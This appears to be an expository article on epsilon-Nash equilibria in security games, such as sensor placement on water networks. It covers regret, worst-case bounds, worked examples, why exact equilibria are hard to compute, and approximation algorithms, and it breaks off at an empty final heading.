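# Epsilon-Nash equilibria as approximations in large security games

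## What is a security game, and what would it mean to solve one?

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards or sensors to protect everything, and an attacker, who chooses what to hit. Game theorists and operations researchers use such models to plan patrols, schedule air marshals and decide where a utility should put its sensors. They usually advise the defender to randomise, with probabilities that limit the damage even if the attacker knows them.

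Solving a security game exactly means finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies, one for each side, such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. This is often infeasible to compute for a large network, so analysts settle for an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, in which a side might still gain by changing its strategy, but by no more than a small amount epsilon. How good a substitute this is depends on what the exact solution would have given the defender.

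### Where the model comes from

The best-known applications protect transport. From 2007 a system called ARMOR randomised the checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport and the dog patrols inside its terminals. IRIS has scheduled US federal air marshals in the same way since 2009, and PROTECT generates Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York and other ports, according to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016). Members of the team behind ARMOR report in *AI for Social Impact* (2020) that the airport police kept using it for another ten years. It is hard to say whether ARMOR stopped any attacks, because attacks are so rare. The police seized more firearms and drugs after they began using it, but that is weak evidence about its effect on terrorism.

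Utilities face a similar problem. Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017), in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, start from a gas company that inspects its pipes once every two or three years, or when somebody reports an emergency. Portable detectors now let its crews check different places on different days, so the company must decide how many detectors it needs and where to put them. The same mathematics applies to police looking for robbers on city streets, firewalls on a computer network and officers watching drug routes.

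The theory is older than these systems. In 1953 John von Neumann published a game of hide-and-seek, and Flood (1968) restated its rules plainly in *The Hide and Seek Game of von Neumann*. A hider picks one cell in a square table of positive numbers, and a seeker picks a row or a column. If the seeker's row or column contains the cell, the hider pays the number in it. Flood solved a table with 2 and 10 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row. The hider should use the cell worth 1 with probability 10/11 and the cell worth 10 with probability 1/11, which makes the expected payment 10/11 whichever row or column the seeker picks. If the hider always used the cell worth 1, a seeker who expected this would collect 1.

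The interdiction game in Washburn and Wood's *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (1995) is a closer ancestor of the patrol problem. An evader chooses a path through a network while an interdictor sets up an inspection point on one link. The interdictor represents US and allied forces trying to stop drugs in Latin America and the Caribbean. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but Washburn and Wood found optimal strategies with efficient network-flow methods, a kind of shortcut that not every security game has.

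### The monitoring model

In *A Network Monitoring Game with Heterogeneous Component Criticality Levels*, Milošević, Dahan and colleagues (2019) define a game on a network with a finite set of components, which are the possible targets, and a finite set of locations where a sensor can go. A sensor at location v watches a fixed group of components, called the monitoring set of v. Monitoring sets may overlap, and every component belongs to at least one.

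The defender places up to b1 sensors. The attacker, without seeing where they are, picks one component e. If at least one sensor watches e, the defender detects the attack, responds in time and loses nothing. Otherwise she loses w_e, the criticality of e, a number above 0 and no greater than 1.

In the water networks that Milošević and colleagues used for their tests, a component is a point where someone could inject a contaminant. A component belongs to the monitoring set of v if water from that point flows past v. Its criticality could represent the share of the population the contaminant would reach, the money lost, or some mixture of harms.

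The model assumes that there is one attack, that the attacker cannot disable a sensor, that a sensor never misses an attack within its monitoring set, and that both sides know the network, the monitoring sets and the number of sensors. Dahan and colleagues relax the first assumption by allowing b2 simultaneous attacks. They count the attacks that go undetected, which amounts to giving every component a criticality of 1. McCann and Dahan (2023), in *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, let some sensors detect better than others. The basic version, with one attack and perfect sensors, still has most of the features that make these games difficult.

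### Why a limited defender randomises

Take a network with three locations and three components, all of criticality 1. A sensor at v1 watches e1 and e2, a sensor at v2 watches e2 and e3, and a sensor at v3 watches e3 and e1. The defender has one sensor. Her losses are:

| Sensor at | Attack on e1 | Attack on e2 | Attack on e3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

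A pure strategy is a single definite choice. The defender chooses one placement of all her sensors, and the attacker chooses one component to attack. Every pure strategy of this defender leaves one component unwatched. If she keeps the sensor at v1, an attacker who finds out will hit e3, and she loses 1. If she moves it to v2 in response, he switches to e1. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because the losing side can always do better by switching to another strategy.

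A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The defender draws a placement from it each day. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, states the usual assumption that the opponent may know the probabilities but not the resulting choice, so only the draw has to stay secret. In the small network, if the defender puts her sensor at each location with probability 1/3, every component goes unwatched one day in three, and no component is an easier target than the others. The defender's expected loss falls from 1 to 1/3 without any new equipment.

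With several sensors, it helps to track the marginal probability of each location, meaning the total probability that it gets a sensor. (For the attacker, the marginal probability of a component is the total probability that he attacks it.) Marginals are much easier to handle than a distribution over whole placements, but they determine how often each component is watched only when the monitoring sets do not overlap. Suppose there are four locations and two sensors, and only v1 and v2 can watch a certain component. If the defender tosses a coin between the placements {v1, v2} and {v3, v4}, she covers each location half the time and watches the component half the time. If she tosses between {v1, v3} and {v2, v4}, the marginals are the same, but she watches the component every day.

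### Equilibrium and the worst case

Write p for the defender's mixed strategy, q for the attacker's, and L(p, q) for the expected loss when they play these against each other. The defender wants L to be small. The model assumes that the attacker wants it to be large, by exactly as much, so that whatever one side loses the other gains. Such a game is zero-sum. (Attackers with other aims need a different analysis.)

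In Dahan and colleagues' original game, the defender's payoff is the number of attacks she detects, and the attacker's payoff is the number she misses. The game is not quite zero-sum because the two payoffs add up to the total number of attacks, which depends only on the attacker. Subtracting that total from the defender's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing how her strategies compare with one another, so the equilibria stay the same.

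A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed strategy of the opponent. A pair (p\*, q\*) is a Nash equilibrium when each strategy is a best response to the other, which in terms of the loss means

L(p\*, q) ≤ L(p\*, q\*) ≤ L(p, q\*) for every p and every q.

The left-hand inequality rules out a better attack on p\*, and the right-hand one rules out a better defence against q\*.

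On its face, this is a statement about stability, and a security manager might reasonably ask why she should care about it. She does not know that the attacker will play q\*, since he may be irrational, badly informed, or following a plan that no model includes. She wants a strategy whose worst case is as good as possible.

In a zero-sum game these are the same thing. Let V be the defender's expected loss at the equilibrium. Since q\* is a best response to p\*, her expected loss under p\* is at most V against any attack. No other strategy can guarantee a smaller loss, because p\* is a best response to q\*, so every defence has an expected loss of at least V against q\*. Game theorists call V the value of the game.

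In *Game Theory, Alive*, Karlin and Peres (2015) call a strategy with the best worst case a safety strategy. They also prove that any pair of safety strategies, one for each side, forms a Nash equilibrium. A game may have many equilibria, but they all have the same value, and the defender needs only one equilibrium strategy and does not have to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

The guarantee also holds against an attacker who has watched the defender for months and worked out her probabilities. This matters for the airport systems ARMOR and IRIS, which use Stackelberg games. In these games, the defender commits to her probabilities first and the attacker responds. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) addresses the concern that this order of play does not fit every case. In a zero-sum game, the defender doesn't need to know whether it does, because the same strategy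 is optimal for her either way.

### The two linear programs

Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024), in *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem*, define solving a zero-sum game as computing a pair of such worst-case strategies. The standard tool is linear programming, which minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The defender's program is:

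- choose probabilities p and a number z so as to minimise z, subject to L(p, e) ≤ z for every component e.

Here z is a ceiling on her expected loss, and the program pushes the ceiling as low as it will go. The constraints mention only pure attacks because no others are necessary. The loss from a mixed attack is a weighted average of the losses from attacks on single components, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it. The attacker's program mirrors the defender's:

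- choose probabilities q and a number y so as to maximise y, subject to L(S, q) ≥ y for every placement S of the sensors.

In both programs the probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1.

Any p and z that satisfy the first set of constraints, and any q and y that satisfy the second, obey y ≤ L(p, q) ≤ z. The value of the game therefore lies between y and z, even if neither side's strategy is optimal. At the optimum, y equals z. This is von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, and it follows from the duality theorem of linear programming because the two programs are duals of each other. The connection dates from October 1947, when George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality that Dantzig described as "eye-popping" (quoted by von Stengel).

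A finite zero-sum game always has a solution, and in principle a computer can find it. But the defender's linear program has one variable for every possible placement of all her sensors, and a real network allows far too many placements to list.

### The three-component network, solved

The small network has only three placements, so both programs fit on a few lines. Let p1, p2 and p3 be the probabilities that the sensor goes to v1, v2 and v3. According to the table, an attack on e1 succeeds only when the sensor is at v2, an attack on e2 only when it is at v3, and an attack on e3 only when it is at v1. The defender's constraints are therefore

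p2 ≤ z, p3 ≤ z and p1 ≤ z.

Adding them gives 1 ≤ 3z, so z cannot be less than 1/3. It equals 1/3 only when all three probabilities are 1/3.

For the attacker, let q1, q2 and q3 be the probabilities of an attack on e1, e2 and e3. A sensor at v1 misses only e3, a sensor at v2 misses only e1, and a sensor at v3 misses only e2, which gives

q3 ≥ y, q1 ≥ y and q2 ≥ y.

The sum is now 1 ≥ 3y, so y is at most 1/3, and again only uniform play reaches it. The upper and lower bounds are both 1/3, so that is the value of the game. This network has exactly one equilibrium, in which both sides choose uniformly at random.

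Milošević and colleagues give a formula for single-sensor games, and it confirms the result. It replaces the defender's probabilities with non-negative weights, one for each location. For each component, the weights of the locations that cannot watch it can total at most 1 divided by the component's criticality. The value of the game is 1 divided by the largest total weight these limits allow. Here each limit caps a single weight at 1, so the largest total is 3 and the value is 1/3.

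Each side's worst-case result is worse if it departs from uniform play. If the defender never uses v3 and splits her time evenly between v1 and v2, she watches e2 every day, but e1 and e3 each go unwatched half the time and her worst-case loss rises to 1/2. An attacker who gives up on e3 and splits his attacks between e1 and e2 does even worse, because a sensor fixed at v1 catches every attack. Smaller departures do less harm. If the defender plays (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), her worst-case loss is 0.4, and if the attacker plays (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), he can count on at least 0.3. An analyst who had only these two strategies would know, without solving the game, that its value lies between 0.3 and 0.4.

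The same network shows why the defender should not prepare for just one predicted attack, even if the prediction is correct. Every defence, including a sensor that never leaves v1, loses exactly 1/3 against an attacker who chooses uniformly. The fixed sensor is therefore a best response to this equilibrium attack. But it is also the worst strategy she could adopt, because an attacker who notices it will hit e3 every time.

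## What does an epsilon-Nash equilibrium promise the defender?

Keeping the sensor at v1 at all times is a best response to the uniform attack, but it exposes the defender to a loss of 1. To protect her, we therefore need to limit what the attacker can gain by changing strategy as well as what she can gain, and an epsilon-Nash equilibrium limits both.

### The definition

Take a pair of strategies (p, q) and a number ε ≥ 0. The pair is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium when

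L(p, e) − ε ≤ L(p, q) ≤ L(S, q) + ε for every component e and every placement S.

The left-hand inequality means that the attacker cannot raise the expected loss by more than ε by changing his attack. The right-hand inequality means that the defender cannot lower it by more than ε by changing her placement. Milošević and colleagues give an equivalent definition with mixed strategies in place of e and S. When ε = 0, the equilibrium is exact.

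A player's regret is what he or she could gain by switching to a best response while the opponent stays put:

- defender's regret = L(p, q) − the smallest L(S, q) over all placements S
- attacker's regret = the largest L(p, e) over all components e − L(p, q)

Neither regret can be negative. The larger of the two is the exploitability of the strategy pair, and it is the smallest ε for which the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Some authors define exploitability as the sum of the two regrets, which can be up to twice as large, so published figures are not always comparable.

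In the three-component network, suppose the defender plays (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the attacker plays uniformly. Every sensor placement has an expected loss of 1/3 against a uniform attack, so the defender's regret is zero. The attacker could raise the expected loss to 0.4 by always hitting e3, which is unwatched whenever the sensor is at v1. His regret is therefore 0.4 − 1/3 = 1/15, or about 0.067, and the pair is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1/15. If the defender uses the fixed sensor against the same attack, her regret is still zero, but the attacker's is 2/3.

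Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) point out in *Multiagent Systems* that, for any ε above zero, a region of ε-Nash equilibria surrounds every exact equilibrium. They add that software for computing "exact" equilibria usually finds approximate ones, because computers round numbers. The ε in that case is around 10⁻¹⁶, which is too small to matter.

### Radner's cartels

The concept goes back at least to the economist Roy Radner, who used it to study collusion between firms. *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980) starts from Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and total output determines the price. Radner's firms play this game a finite number of times and settle for getting close to their best responses. If the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, there are equilibria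 in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms and the industry is short-lived, every equilibrium is close to the competitive one, according to Radner's summary.

Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, reduce the argument to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player loses 1. Both players cooperate until somebody defects, then defect in every later period. If they are patient, defecting raises a player's total payoff only in the last period, when it gains 1. Suppose there are 501 periods and payoffs lose 1% of their value for each period of delay. The gain from defecting in the last period is then worth about 0.0066 at the start, so cooperation is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium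 with ε = 0.007. Each player collects a total worth almost 199, compared with nothing in the exact equilibrium, where both defect throughout.

Radner uses ε to describe players who ignore small gains. Whether a gain is small also depends on when players calculate it. Mailath and colleagues note that a player who evaluates the last defection when the time comes sees a gain of 1. In a security game, ε usually measures the remaining calculation error, and it would be unwise to assume that the attacker will ignore small gains. The defender needs to know how much she loses if the attacker takes every gain he can find.

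### From regret to worst-case loss

Let U be the defender's worst-case loss under p, which is the largest L(p, e). Let G be the attacker's guaranteed gain under q, which is the smallest L(S, q). The two regrets add up to

(L(p, q) − G) + (U − L(p, q)) = U − G.

When the two regrets are added, the expected loss L(p, q) cancels, leaving U − G. The value of the game, V, lies between G and U, as with the bounds from the two linear programs. The defender's shortfall, U − V, is the amount by which her worst case exceeds the best possible one, so it is at most U − G. If neither regret exceeds ε, the shortfall is at most 2ε.

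Conversely, bounds on the players' payoffs can show that a pair of strategies is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. Suppose the defender's strategy limits her worst-case loss to at most some upper bound, and the attacker's strategy guarantees him at least some lower bound. The difference between the bounds is the certified gap. The two players' regrets are non-negative and sum to at most this gap, so neither regret can exceed it. The pair is therefore an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with ε equal to the gap, and the shortfall is at most ε instead of 2ε. Milošević and colleagues obtain their ε this way, using strategies based on set covers and set packings.

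Three pairs of strategies on the small network show how much this matters:

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's regret | Attacker's regret | Smallest ε | U − G | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | uniform | 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| sensor sometimes idle | uniform | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

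The top two rows have the same defence and the same worst case. Only the attacker's strategy changes, but ε falls from 0.067 to 0.06, which is slightly too low to be a limit on the defender's shortfall. U − G is a safe limit in both rows.

In the bottom row, the defender leaves the sensor in the van on 3 days out of 30 and puts it at v1 on 11 days, at v2 on 8 and at v3 on 8. An attack on e3 now succeeds on 14 days out of 30, and an attack on either of the other components succeeds on 11. Against a uniform attacker she loses 0.4 on average, while her best response would lose 1/3. The attacker could raise her loss to 0.467 by always attacking e3. Each player's regret is 1/15, so ε is the same as in the top row, but the shortfall is twice as large. The factor of 2 in the general bound is therefore sometimes necessary.

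### When every choice must be nearly optimal

The defender loses 1 against any attack on days when the sensor stays in the van, but these days are rare enough that her regret is only 1/15. A stricter definition, the ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium, does not let her average out such a poor choice. It requires every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability to have an expected payoff within ε of the best available against the opponent's strategy (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022, *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*).

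By this standard, the defence with the idle sensor needs an ε of 2/3, ten times as much as before. The pair in the top row also needs a larger ε, 1/10 instead of 1/15, because the attacker earns 0.3 when he hits e1 or e2 and could have earned 0.4 from e3.

Every well-supported equilibrium is also an ordinary approximate equilibrium with the same ε. A lemma in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) gives an efficient way to turn an ordinary approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one, but the ordinary one must start with an error of ε²/8. For a final error of 0.1, the starting error must be 0.00125. In two-player games that need not be zero-sum, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the first efficient algorithm for well-supported equilibria guaranteed an error of at most 2/3. Progress was slow for more than a decade, until Deligkas and colleagues lowered the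 guarantee to 1/2. For ordinary approximate equilibria, Briest, Goldberg and Roeglin (2008) already cited an algorithm that reaches 0.3393.

A defender in a zero-sum game does not need the stricter version to limit her losses, because U already accounts for the worst case, but it can help her find waste in her defence. The uniform attack is optimal for the attacker in this network, and an equilibrium defence uses only placements that are best responses to every optimal attack. She can therefore rule out the idle days. If she splits them equally between v2 and v3, her worst-case loss falls from 0.467 to 0.367.

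Papers use the term "ε-Nash equilibrium" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing results. Daskalakis (2013), in *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*, uses it for the strict version and calls the ordinary version an "ε-approximate Nash equilibrium". Milošević and colleagues use "ε-Nash equilibrium" for the ordinary version, as do Dahan and colleagues.

### Small regret, similar payoffs and similar strategies

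When somebody describes a pair of strategies as close to equilibrium, they could mean that the players' regrets are small, that the payoffs are near those of an exact equilibrium, or that the probabilities are. The definition concerns only the regrets. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give a two-by-two game in which small regrets go with very different payoffs. Here it is with ε = 0.01, and with the row player's payoff first:

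| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1.005, 1 | 500, 500 |

At Top and Left, each player gets 1. The row player could gain only 0.005 by switching to Bottom, and the column player would lose 1 by switching to Right, so this is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. But Bottom is always better than Top for the row player, and when he plays Bottom, the column player does better with Right. The only exact equilibrium is therefore Bottom and Right, which pays each player 500.

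The definition doesn't capture this because it covers only one player's switch at a time. The row player gains very little by moving to Bottom alone, but his move gives the column player a reason to move too, and then both gain enormously. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta prove in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* that every exact equilibrium has a fairly simple approximate one with nearly the same payoffs. But an analyst's algorithm may return a different approximate equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its payoffs are close to those of an exact one.

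In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than another, so they cannot miss a joint gain of this kind. The expected loss L(p, q) is also within ε of the value of the game, V. The attacker's regret is at most ε, so L(p, q) is at least U − ε, and U is at least V. The defender's regret is at most ε, so L(p, q) is at most G + ε, and G is at most V. For the pair in the middle row of the earlier table, the expected loss is 0.34 and the value is 0.333.

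Dahan and colleagues need an extra step because their original game is not quite zero-sum. They show that when the network is large compared with both sides' resources, the attacker uses all b2 of his attacks in every exact equilibrium and in their approximate one. With the number of attacks fixed, both players' payoffs are within ε of their exact equilibrium payoffs. They state this in the theorem separately from the limit on regret.

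Similar payoffs alone, however, are of little use to the defender. The fixed sensor exactly matches the value of the game against the uniform attack, but its worst case is still 1. The defender also needs the limit on the attacker's regret.

Even in a zero-sum game, strategies with small regret can differ greatly from exact equilibrium strategies. Suppose a sensor at v1 covers a pumping station of criticality 1, while a sensor at v2 covers both the pumping station and a hydrant of criticality 0.01. If the defender has one sensor, her only equilibrium strategy is to use v2 every day, and the value of the game is 0. If she uses v1 every day instead, she can lose at most 0.01. Together with an attack on the hydrant, this strategy forms an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.01, although she never uses v2. The difference matters little to her, but it would matter more to an engineer who used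 her probabilities to decide where to install permanent equipment.

The three-component network allows less variation between strategies. If the defender's shortfall there is at most d, no location can have a probability above 1/3 + d, so none can have one below 1/3 − 2d. How closely the strategies must agree therefore depends on the network as well as on ε.

### How small is a small epsilon?

Epsilon is in the same units as the losses. If a criticality of 1 stands for contaminated water reaching 90,000 people, an ε of 1/15 stands for 6,000 people. Multiplying all the losses by ten multiplies ε by ten without making the strategies any worse. Briest and colleagues say this is why researchers restrict payoffs to between 0 and 1 before comparing algorithms. The monitoring model likewise limits criticality to 1.

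Even on a common payoff scale, a small ε can be easy to achieve. *nash equilibrium for sparse games part deux* (2009), a blog post, reports an observation by the computer scientist Shanghua Teng about games in which most payoffs are zero. If each player has n pure strategies, and at most k of the payoffs in any row or column are nonzero, then choosing uniformly at random is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with ε = k/n. No strategy can earn more than k/n on average against a uniform opponent, so neither player can gain more than that by switching. With 1,000 strategies and k = 10, this gives ε = 0.01 without any equilibrium computation.

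The same thing can happen in a well-protected network. Suppose the certified gap is 0.05. If the value of the game is 0.5, the defender's worst-case loss is at most 0.55, which is 10% more than the best she could do. If the value is 0.02, the same additive error means her loss could be as high as 0.07, a relative error (the shortfall divided by the value) of 250%.

In their numerical tests, Milošević and colleagues use a relative measure, dividing the defender's worst-case loss by the value V. An analyst who does not know V can still put an upper limit on the relative error by dividing the gap by the lower bound G, since V is never smaller than G. With bounds of 0.3 and 0.4, the relative error is at most a third, and in the small network it is a fifth. This method doesn't work if G is 0, which is common when the attacker's strategy is poor.

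Relative error also has a weakness. Daskalakis points out that it changes when the same amount is added to all the payoffs, although not when they are all multiplied by the same positive number. The reverse is true of additive error. In his example, a poker player could improve her expected result by $100,000 in one case by raising her winnings from $1 million to $1.1 million, and in another by turning a $100,000 loss into nothing. It is debatable whether she has an equally strong reason to change her play in both cases.

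The defender's relative error depends on whether she counts missed or detected attacks. Suppose that, in a network with one attack and criticalities of 1, she misses 7% of attacks when she could have kept this to 2% at worst. Her relative error is 250% if she counts missed attacks, but only about 5% if she counts detected attacks, since she catches 93% when she could have caught 98%. The additive error is 0.05 either way. The 250% is probably more useful to somebody who has to deal with the consequences of the missed attacks.

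Extra precision eventually stops being useful because criticalities are estimates. Mailath and colleagues show that an exact equilibrium of one game is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of any other game whose payoffs differ from it by at most ε/2. If each criticality could be wrong by up to 0.02, an exact equilibrium of the model is guaranteed only to be an approximate equilibrium of the real contest, with ε = 0.04. Reducing the computational error from 0.001 to zero would then make little difference to the defender.

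## Why are exact equilibria hard to compute in large security games?

For a large network, an analyst may never get near an error of 0.001. The payoff table of a zero-sum game can be far too large to write down, and if a game is not zero-sum, an equilibrium can be hard to find even when the table is small. The main difficulty in security games is the size of the table. Security games with a single attack avoid the other difficulty because of how their payoffs are structured.

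### Counting the placements

A defender with 200 possible locations has 200 placements for one sensor and 19,900 for two. After that the number grows quickly:

| Sensors in use | Placements at 200 locations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 19,900 |
| 3 | 1,313,400 |
| 5 | about 2.5 billion |
| 10 | about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |

The defender may also leave some sensors idle, which brings the total for ten sensors to about 2.37 × 10¹⁶ placements. If the attacker can hit up to ten of 200 components at once, he has the same number of attack plans. Each of the two linear programs has about 2.37 × 10¹⁶ variables and as many constraints. Storing the defender's probabilities, at eight bytes each, would take about 190 petabytes. Excluding placements with idle sensors, which is safe because an extra sensor never hurts her, would reduce her total by only about 5%.

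Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Linear programming is efficient in this sense when the input is the payoff table. But a security manager starts with a much smaller input, a list of locations and what a sensor at each one can monitor, and the payoff table grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, therefore counts an algorithm as efficient only if its running time is polynomial in the number of targets. Dahan and colleagues put the number of pure strategies in a large network at up to 10⁶⁰ for each player, and a defender with 32 sensors and 1,000 locations has more than that.

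The attacker's plans are less of an obstacle. Dahan and colleagues prove that the defender's equilibrium strategies do not depend on the number of attacks, as long as that number is smaller than m\*, the size of the largest group of components in which no single sensor can watch two. The defender can then plan as if there were a single attack, which cuts the number of constraints from 2.37 × 10¹⁶ to 200 but does not reduce the number of variables.

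According to Xu, when there is one attack and n targets, the defender always has an optimal strategy that mixes at most n + 1 placements. With the 200 targets here, 201 placements would be enough, but it is hard to find out which ones.

### When one side's loss is not the other's gain

Suppose the attacker cares about publicity and the defender about lives. The game is no longer zero-sum, and in general the two linear programs no longer solve it. To see why, add up the players' regrets. In any two-player game the sum is

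(player 1's best payoff against q) + (player 2's best payoff against p) − (the two players' expected payoffs added together).

Player 1's best payoff depends only on q, and player 2's only on p. The last term is zero in a zero-sum game, so each linear program can handle one side's strategy separately. In other games, the term depends on p and q jointly. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, note that each regret is convex (bowl-shaped) in either strategy alone, but not necessarily in both together. An algorithm that improves the two strategies step by step can therefore get stuck at a pair that is not an equilibrium.

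John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, so the difficulty lies in finding one. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution is likewise guaranteed to exist. The standard example, End-of-Line, uses points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A short program gives the neighbours of any point. Given a point with an arrow out but none in, the task is to find another point where a line begins or ends. There must be one, because the line from the first point cannot loop back on itself and has to stop somewhere. But a program that labels points with 100 binary digits can describe 2¹⁰⁰ of them, too many to visit one by one, and nobody knows an efficient method.

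A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* proves that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with only two players. This is strong evidence, although not proof, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. In a game with n pure strategies, the problem stays PPAD-complete even if we allow an error ε that shrinks in proportion to some power of 1/n, as Golowich (2026) explains in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*.

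### Approximation by sampling

Approximation is more promising if ε can stay fixed as the game grows. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that every two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1 has an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player mixes over only on the order of ln n/ε² pure strategies, where n is the number available to each player.

Their thought experiment starts from an exact equilibrium, which exists even if nobody has computed it. Each player draws k pure strategies at random from his or her equilibrium strategy, allowing repeats, and then chooses uniformly among the draws. Against any one pure strategy of the opponent, the chance that the average payoff over the draws differs from the original mixture's payoff by more than ε/2 falls exponentially as kε² grows. With n pure strategies per player, k need only grow in proportion to ln n/ε² for all the averages to be this accurate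 at once with positive probability.

Every sampled strategy was a best response in the exact equilibrium. Sampling lowers its payoff by at most ε/2 and raises the payoff of the best alternative by at most ε/2, so neither player's regret exceeds ε. These bounds hold with positive probability, so at least one pair of samples must satisfy them. The algorithm tries all pairs until it finds one that works, which takes n^(O(ln n/ε²)) time.

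The algorithm would take far too many steps on the networks that Dahan and colleagues have in mind. If n is 10⁶⁰, ln n is about 138. With ε = 0.1, ln n/ε² is about 13,800, so even if the hidden constant were only 1, the number of steps would be 10⁶⁰ raised to the power 13,800, which has about 829,000 digits. Raising ε to 0.5 reduces this to about 33,000 digits. Even for a game with 1,000 strategies for each player, the number of steps at ε = 0.1 would have more than 2,000 digits. Dahan and colleagues call the algorithm "practically inapplicable", which seems fair. The sampling argument is still informative because it shows that good strategies can be short even when there are 10⁶⁰ placements to choose from.

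A much faster algorithm for every fixed ε probably doesn't exist. In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein proved that, for some sufficiently small fixed ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes roughly n^(log n) time. This is quasi-polynomial, slower than any fixed power of n but much faster than exponential. His proof assumes that End-of-Line takes exponential time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. Golowich adds a second assumption, PCP for PPAD, and shows that the 1/ε² in the running time is also essentially unavoidable when ε shrinks as the game grows. Deng and colleagues cite an OpenAI preprint that reports a proof of PCP for PPAD.

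Rubinstein's assumption is modelled on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a similar conjecture about a problem in logic. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in the autumn of 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that these algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. Deng and colleagues point out that such a small speedup does not directly contradict the version for PPAD, which already allows for it. Rubinstein's result therefore stands for now, although its assumption may look less safe than it did a year ago.

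### How small an error is possible in polynomial time?

Polynomial-time algorithms do exist for larger errors. One by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees ε = 1/2 and can be run by hand on the three-component network. It starts with any defence, say the sensor at v1. The attacker's best response is to hit e3, and the defender's best response to that is to move the sensor to v2. The defender then splits her time equally between v1 and v2, while the attacker always hits e3. In any game, the player who splits her time is playing a best response half the time, and the other player's strategy is a best response to what she plays the other half, so neither player's regret can exceed 1/2. Here the defender's regret is exactly 1/2, because she misses every attack when the sensor is at v1.

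Later algorithms lowered the guaranteed error to 0.382, 0.364 and then 0.3393. Fifteen years later, Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3, and in October 2026 Li and Li reached about 0.3095. Rubinstein's result rules out polynomial-time algorithms only for some much smaller error, so it is unknown whether they exist for the errors in between.

An ε of 0.31 would be of little use to a defender anyway. In the three-component network the value of the game is 1/3, so her shortfall can never exceed 2/3, and if each player has a regret of 0.31, it can be as large as 0.62.

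### Why security games escape

The hardness of general two-player games doesn't extend to security games with one attack, even when they aren't zero-sum. Xu uses a transformation from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that keeps the attacker's payoffs and replaces the defender's with the negatives of the attacker's. The defender's equilibrium strategy in the resulting zero-sum game is also an equilibrium strategy in the original one. Rescaling the attack probabilities gives the attacker's equilibrium strategy in the original game.

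Suppose a defender has one guard to protect a monument and a substation. If the attacker hits the unguarded monument, he gains 2 and the defender loses 1. If he hits the unguarded substation, he gains 1 and the defender loses 3. Both get 0 if he attacks a guarded target. In the zero-sum version, where the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, she guards the monument with probability 2/3 and the substation with probability 1/3, so attacking either target gives him an expected gain of 2/3. He attacks the monument with probability 1/3 and the substation with probability 2/3.

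If the attacker used those probabilities in the original game, the defender would guard the substation every day, because it matters much more to her. So he has to attack the monument with probability 3/4 and the substation with probability 1/4. A guard at either target then prevents an average loss of 3/4, and she has no reason to move him. Her probabilities stay the same because they depend only on what the attacker wants, which may surprise a manager who expected to guard the more important target more often.

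The transformation works because the defender always prefers the attacked target to be guarded, the attacker always prefers it to be unguarded, and the other targets affect neither player's payoff. However, the transformation does not reduce the number of placements.

### Equilibrium and best response

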